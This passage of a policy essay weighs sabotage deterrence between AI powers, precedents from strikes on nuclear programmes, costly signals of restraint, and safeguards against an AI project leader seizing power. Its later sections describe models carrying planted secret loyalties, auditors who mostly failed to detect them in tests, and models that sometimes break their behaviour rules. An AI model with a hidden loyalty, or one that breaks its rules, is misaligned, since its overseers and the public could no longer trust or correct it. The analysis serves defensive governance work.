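With these numbers, a decent offer is slightly more effective than the threat of widespread damage, and it hurts nobody. This supports the proposal's inspections and agreements more than its sabotage. However, the offer is worth 40 only if the leading state trusts its rival to keep it, and a state that is growing stronger has trouble making any promise believable.

Hendrycks and Khoja no longer claim that the threat of sabotage must stop a determined state. They say it would still be useful if it pushed the state to use safer methods or spend money on protection. This position is easier to defend than the original comparison with nuclear deterrence, because nuclear deterrence would have been a disaster if it had worked only some of the time.

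### Vulnerable or resilient?

RAND researchers have since proposed the opposite approach. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, to monitor each other closely, to stay roughly equal, and above all to become less vulnerable to harm. Frelinger and Mueller's 2026 plan for an AI industry that could survive an attack fits this approach, and it sets no limit on the pace of AI development.

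Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In his view, deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that there is no single moment when anyone could gain total power. If he is right, a state has little reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think automated research could produce such a moment.

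Delaney writes that people who favour MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to monitor the projects and interfere with them without using missiles. People who would rather the United States raced ahead should protect its projects as well as they can. But a company that leaves its systems open to Chinese intelligence may also leave them open to criminals, or to an insider who wants to plant a secret loyalty. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that even stealing a model could count as a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft would also put a dangerous system in more hands.

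Inviting inspectors into an AI project seems safer than leaving its security weak. Inspectors can tell a foreign government what it needs to know without exposing the model to theft, and the project could remain well protected during their visits.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Attacks on nuclear programmes are probably the best available evidence, and their record is mixed.

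Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack prompted Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, though it also forced the Iraqis onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Other Iraqi scientists disputed much of what Hamza said, so his figures may be too high. Still, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991, and the war and the inspections afterwards ended the programme.

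Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor turned out better for Israel, since Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But Syria had depended heavily on North Korean help and fell into civil war a few years later, so the case may be weak evidence of what a rich and stable country would do.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, covers attacks on nuclear programs beyond these famous cases, including all those the two found that states had carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to plan an attack when they had recently fought the country seeking the bomb, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Many of the attacks that went ahead took place during existing wars, such as the Second World War and the Iran-Iraq War.

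Attacks that states considered but didn't carry out may be more relevant to AI than the ones they did. In 1969, five years after China tested its first nuclear bomb, Soviet officials asked how Washington would react if they struck China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union held back. Governments have openly bombed the nuclear programmes of states without nuclear weapons, but MAIM would often require them to threaten a state that already has hundreds or thousands.

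Iran's nuclear program is the longest test of such a threat. Israel warned for years that it might attack. Around 2010 a computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand of Iran's centrifuges for enriching uranium. Assassins also killed several scientists. Iran kept enriching uranium and built one of its plants inside a mountain. Yet in March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a bomb, so the threats may have discouraged it from taking that last step even though they failed to stop enrichment.

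Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. An early report by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. In July the Pentagon estimated one to two years, while the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. A good estimate of the delay requires knowing where that uranium is and whether Iran can use it.

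By contrast, the agreement Iran signed in 2015 cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98 percent and lengthened the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The agreement held until the United States withdrew in 2018, and inspectors could monitor Iran's nuclear program in the meantime. Fear of an attack may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect. Sanctions probably helped too, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

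### How an AI project differs from an enrichment plant

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is harder to control than nuclear technology. Enrichment plants have few other uses and leave visible signs, and inspectors can weigh their output. Civilian and military AI, by contrast, run on much the same chips and software. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell them apart might also learn a country's commercial and military secrets.

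AI projects have some physical weaknesses that nuclear programmes lack. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much power as a city, while Iran could hide centrifuges in a modest hall. The best chips come from very few factories, so an attacker might delay replacements for a long time.

A bigger problem is that the model may survive the attack. Inspectors lost track of uranium that would fit in a few dozen containers, and a trained model fits on a handful of drives. After wrecking a data centre, an attacker could not be sure that the other side had lost the model, or that it was not already running somewhere else. Osirak also suggests that a company that had published its results and let auditors in might respond to an attack by continuing in secret under military control.

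Time also matters more in AI. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States. If so, an attack that delayed the United States by six months could bring China level, and one that delayed it by a year could put China ahead. The United States would then have the same reason to sabotage China. Unless both stopped, each successful attack would create a new leader that another country had reason to attack.

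### Is it right to threaten sabotage?

Philosophers who wrote about nuclear weapons disagreed over whether a state may threaten an act that would be wrong to carry out. Gregory Kavka argued in "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978) that it might be right to form the intention to retaliate, if that prevented a war, even though retaliating would be wrong. Others thought it wicked to intend mass murder under any conditions.

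This defence is less useful for MAIM. A nuclear threat succeeds if nobody ever carries it out, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to disrupt a project whenever they see it as an imminent threat. A government that adopted the policy would have to plan on using it, so each step on the escalation ladder needs its own justification. Spying on a laboratory or spoiling a training run harms few people, and a project leader who had refused reasonable inspections would have little right to complain. Killing the project's researchers is harder to justify, since many of them would not be morally liable to be killed.

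Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for total power through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage proportionate self-defence. This is hard to reconcile with Walzer's tests, which require a manifest intent to injure, because a company that automates its research to sell better products has not shown such an intent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state reveals its intentions if it ignores repeated warnings, refuses transparency and hardens its project against attack. Refusing transparency is decent evidence of intent, but hardening is much weaker evidence, because anyone whose systems had just been sabotaged would protect them better. The attacker would then be treating the effect of its own attack as proof that it had been right to attack.

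The higher steps of escalation would harm civilians even if they were not the targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to put the most powerful projects in remote places and to spare data centres that serve ordinary customers. Remote sites would keep attacks away from residential areas, but a strike could still harm patients in a hospital that relies on the data centre. In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and banks and other businesses lost services. Mueller notes that a state might deliberately place targets near civilians to convince an enemy that an attack would lead to escalation. To keep the most powerful projects separate from ordinary services, governments would need an enforceable agreement and the cooperation of the private companies that own most of the computing capacity.

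Any other state could also adopt the policy. Delaney points out that the logic applies to any pair of rivals, and that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it has less hope of catching up. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. If five states each had an independent 5 percent chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that an American project had crossed the line and attacking it, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 23 percent. Requiring several states to agree first would prevent many of these attacks, but that rule would be much narrower than MAIM, which lets any rival act on its own judgement.

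Even a stable balance might do little to protect people inside the leading country. The project leader could respond to a foreign threat by cutting off outside contacts, replacing staff who might be spies and asking for emergency powers, which would make it harder for domestic institutions to restrain her. If she accepted foreign inspectors instead, they would look for signs that she was about to dominate their government, and would have no particular reason to ask whether her own country's courts could still give her orders.

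## Limits on the leader that would make resistance unnecessary

A parliament could require the project leader to prove that her country's courts can still give her orders, which foreign inspectors may not care about. If parliament could impose binding limits on her before she became too strong to restrain, her engineers would have no need to attack her, and so no justification for it. A rival government would likewise have little reason to bomb her data centres if it could be sure of keeping its independence.

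If a leader refused limits that were fair and easy to accept, that would be evidence that she is dangerous, but how strong the evidence is depends on how often harmless leaders would refuse them too.

### What a refusal proves

Suppose one leading AI project in ten has a leader who means to seize power. Parliament proposes audits that would barely burden an honest company, and 80 percent of the dangerous leaders refuse them, but only 10 percent of the harmless ones do. The chance that a leader who refuses is dangerous is then 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or 47 percent. If the audits were so burdensome that half the harmless leaders refused too, the chance would fall to 15 percent.

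Dangerous leaders can also foresee that refusing an audit will look suspicious. If only 20 percent of them refuse and the rest accept, hoping to fool the auditors, the chance that a leader who refuses is dangerous falls to 18 percent. The audits therefore have to be good enough to catch a leader who accepts them in bad faith.

Outsiders can badly misread a leader's refusal to allow inspections, as happened with Iraq. Saddam Hussein had no weapons stockpiles, but he kept UN inspectors out from the end of 1998 until November 2002, and American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond.

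The project leader may have better reasons than Saddam's for refusing an audit. Auditors could leak her methods to a rival, and her military contracts may forbid her to show them classified work. She may also fear that the president would use the auditors to punish a company he disliked, which is plausible given the government's treatment of Anthropic. Parliament can find out whether these are her real reasons by removing them. For example, a court could appoint auditors with security clearance and let them work only on her premises. If she still refused, few innocent explanations would remain. Even then, the next step would be a court order, and her refusal would not justify harming her employees.

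### How a powerful state could show restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They see two main difficulties. Incentives change as power grows, so a penalty that would deter the United States today may be trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Intentions also change, because new leaders take office and power can corrupt those who hold it.

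They consider four kinds of costly signal, a term for actions that reassure others because of what they cost or put at risk:

- Tying hands means making a promise that would be costly to break. The United States could publicly pledge to respect its rivals' sovereignty, and a president who broke the pledge would lose the trust of voters and allies. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them.
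- Sunk costs are costs that a state pays at once, whatever it does later. An example is money spent on making AI models follow their rules. Patell and Guest think such costs are poorly suited to showing restraint.
- Installment costs also don't depend on how the state behaves, but it pays them over time, as it would if it kept that research going for years. They have the same weakness.
- Reducible costs are costs that a state can recover by keeping its promise. It might deposit assets with a third party and forfeit them if it attacked. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising signals, though it is unfamiliar and the deposit might be too small.

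A simplified version of their model shows why sunk costs fail. Suppose a rival will attack unless it sees the signal, and the leading state would lose 10 in the war. A restrained state would give up as much as 10 to send the signal and avoid the war. An aggressive state that expected to gain 50 from dominating its rival would give up as much as 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 50. Any signal that required giving up enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore deter the restrained one too.

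A penalty for attacking works better. If it is at least 50, even the aggressive state has no reason to attack, and a restrained state never incurs it. The rival then doesn't need to know which kind of state it faces. But the gains from dominating the world might be so large that nobody could devise a penalty to match them.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement could last indefinitely, whereas with an ordinary deposit the United States might wait to get its money back and then attack. The United States might still capture the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. The arrangement would also be of little use if the United States had enough chips at home.

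Changing intentions are harder to deal with. With the figures used earlier, a rival in the model attacks if it thinks the chance of aggression is above 10 percent. Suppose each change of government in Washington has a 5 percent chance of bringing in an aggressive one. The chance of at least one aggressive government is just under 10 percent after two changes and about 14 percent after three. Even a completely sincere president could therefore reassure a rival for only a few elections.

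Patell and Guest say that a record of restraint makes promises more believable. Five days after the date on their paper, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons, but a decisive American advantage would put China in something like Iran's position, so Chinese officials could reasonably draw lessons from the war.

### Making an attack impossible

A foreclosure guarantee would go further than any of these signals by making it very hard or impossible for a state to dominate its rivals. The state's AI systems might lack the necessary capabilities, or refuse to use them even when the government told them to. Such a guarantee would completely reassure rivals if they could be confident in it. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone could provide one soon, because developers can't reliably make models refuse requests. Rivals would also have to check every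 system they knew about and rule out secret ones. Ordinary scientific research might still produce inventions that the government could turn into weapons without further help from AI.

A model might also help to build a successor that lacked the guarantee. Developers could try to make each generation pass the guarantee on to the next, but a technique that reliably preserved respect for other countries' sovereignty might equally preserve a secret loyalty to one person. The technique would also make mistakes harder to correct.

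"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and both sides would have reasons to fool the sensors that determine whether an attack has begun. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace, since this requires only tracking the missile's location.

A mechanism could also cut the power to American military data centres if it detected an American first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent retaliation. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered that process in August 2025. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions a month later, but they refused to recognise it. A power cut would not depend on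 other governments' cooperation, though a false alarm could disable a country's defences when it needed them most.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today. Their more practical proposals are weaker:

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Hold regular talks about how the United States would use powerful AI | Promises made in private cost almost nothing |
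| Rules for models | Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave | Models sometimes break the rules, and developers can change them |
| Limits in hardware | Build chips that block certain dangerous capabilities | The technology may take several years, and general research could still lead to weapons |
| Appointments | Choose officials with a record of restraint | Outsiders may not notice that record, and power may change the officials |
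| Secret weapons programmes | Stop the defence secretary from limiting reports on AI-derived weapons to a few people in Congress | The change could suggest that such weapons are coming |
| War powers | Require the president to consult Congress before using force | A quick attack by machines could fall outside the law |

A war powers law would need careful wording to cover AI-run attacks. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-run first strike might fall outside that definition because it could involve no human soldiers and end within hours.

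Patell and Guest think none of these measures would be enough on its own, but several together might be, because real rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival will attack if it puts the overall risk above 10 percent. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then abuse it. The overall risk is 15 percent, so the rival attacks. If restraint lowers the last estimate to 30 percent, the overall risk falls to 9 percent and the rival does not attack. Modest measures therefore shouldn't be dismissed, although an alarming intelligence report could quickly push the estimate back up.

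None of this necessarily helps the leader's own citizens. She could respect every foreign border and still rule her country without checks. Stronger powers for Congress would protect both citizens and foreigners, because they would make it harder for a president to act alone at home or abroad.

### Resilience and mutual promises

The AGI Rideout strategy doesn't require a rival to trust American intentions. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter any AI-enabled weapons a rival might suddenly acquire. They think the country should prioritize avoiding disaster, whichever way the race goes.

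A resilient industry makes an attack less useful, but it doesn't remove the reason for one. If the project leader moved her servers inside a mountain, her engineers could no longer damage them, but they would have just as much to fear from her. It helps more if the party that feels threatened is resilient. A rival whose forces and power grids could survive whatever the Americans built would have less reason to attack first. The strategy would therefore be more reassuring if both countries adopted it.

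Even defensive preparations can look threatening. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) considers scenarios in which a country that copes slightly better with AI accidents gradually gains a decisive competitive edge. If that is possible, a rival might see American resilience as another way for the United States to get ahead.

Mazarr would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They could cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would make its promise official doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. In Root's simplest model, both countries choose sabotage.

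Resilience could make those promises easier to keep. Suppose keeping the promise is worth 10 to each country, and sabotaging a rival that keeps it is worth 12. If better protection in both countries reduces the value of sabotage to 9, neither gains by cheating. But if only the United States has protected its data centres, it can still gain 2 by attacking China's, so the two countries would need to become resilient at about the same time.

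Mazarr's plan also depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If he is right, a country that has fallen slightly behind can promise not to attack and still catch up. But if one country suddenly moved far ahead, the other would have promised to do nothing while it lost its independence, and it might well break that promise. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that Chinese experts did not expect such a moment, but he accepted that this could change if a single clear threshold appeared.

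### Safeguards inside companies and governments

Citizens have an advantage over foreign governments, because their courts can enforce limits on the project leader while she is still too weak to defy them. Forethought proposes limits for both companies and governments. The security measures it proposes have to work against senior executives as well as hackers, since a chief executive is especially well placed to give a model a secret loyalty.

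To find secret loyalties, Forethought wants independent auditors to examine the inside of each model and its training data, and ideally the code and the records of every change to it. In the 2026 tests, auditors without such access rarely caught secretly loyal models. Different teams would control different stages of development. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that people could tell if the model was altered later. A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty acquired during training, so Forethought also wants a team to try to plant such a loyalty under realistic conditions and see whether the company's defences catch it.

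Forethought would also stop a few people from keeping the most powerful systems to themselves, but who got access would depend on what the systems could do:

- AI that gives strategic advice would be public where possible. Otherwise it would go to staff, auditors, all the political parties and foreign governments.
- AI that is good at hacking would go first to the people who secure important systems, especially those of AI companies and the armed forces.
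- AI that can do AI research would go to employees and auditors, so that no executive could plant a loyalty too sophisticated for them to detect.
- AI that can design weapons would stay in few hands, but several government bodies would oversee its use.

This seems a sensible way to limit both coups and the spread of dangerous technology. But access to the same model would not make people equal if the project leader had a thousand times as much computing power to run it.

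Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, so that no single one could corrupt enough systems for a coup. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different companies in their design work, or one AI company could corrupt all their products. A single national AI project would defeat this safeguard, because the government would have no other supplier.

Several suppliers may still not be enough. With three equal suppliers, each would provide a third of military AI systems, and Davidson thinks 10 percent could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. Human commanders would still need the power to order the rest to act. Forethought also suggests dividing command among many officers, or requiring several people to approve large operations and letting a court veto unlawful ones. It wants autonomous weapons to have a simple off-switch that humans control. The leader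 must not control that switch, or she could use it to disable the systems that opposed her.

A leader might remove these safeguards on her way to power. Forethought gives several reasons to adopt them anyway, and the most persuasive is that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance. An audit that a determined plotter could evade might still stop someone who would otherwise have been tempted. Powerful people also have a reason to support safeguards while they don't know which of them will end up with the most power.

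Forethought also argued in 2025 that some safeguards would be hard to remove, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War has weakened that argument. The department could exclude Anthropic and buy from other companies without rewriting Anthropic's terms. It had made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, so excluding Anthropic also left it with fewer suppliers to check one another. The department would find it harder to avoid limits set in legislation.

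### What existed by December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company promised to monitor its own models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the auditors' reports.

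At a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

Mondaq notes that the accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The accord also doesn't name the auditors or set detailed standards for what they must test. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported the day after the signing that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

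The accord is a step towards outside checks, but the dangers it lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems, not takeovers by people. An auditor could approve every control at the project leader's company without asking whom the army's robots would obey. The promises also bind only the companies, so they would not restrain a head of state.

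An auditor who visited once a year might miss a loyalty planted in a model between visits. Evaluators embedded in the company could watch the training as it happened, but the accord doesn't require companies to let them in. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, with mixed results. Dozens worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when one of its trading units lost about $6 billion, and they did not grasp the danger until newspapers reported it. Evaluators in an AI company would need the right to see whatever they asked for and somebody outside the company to report to.

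State laws provide only some of these limits. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and explain how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any. Congress may also override some state laws on frontier AI.

New York City already has an audit law for a different kind of AI. Since 2023, employers there who use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. An audit law for AI companies should not let the project leader decide whether it applies.

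If her company had signed the accord, she could meet both deadlines and still be beyond anyone's control by spring. She could choose an auditor who never looked at the robots' training data, and directors who owed their seats to her. A legislature could prevent this by having a court choose an auditor who has access to the training data and must report to the court as well as to her board.
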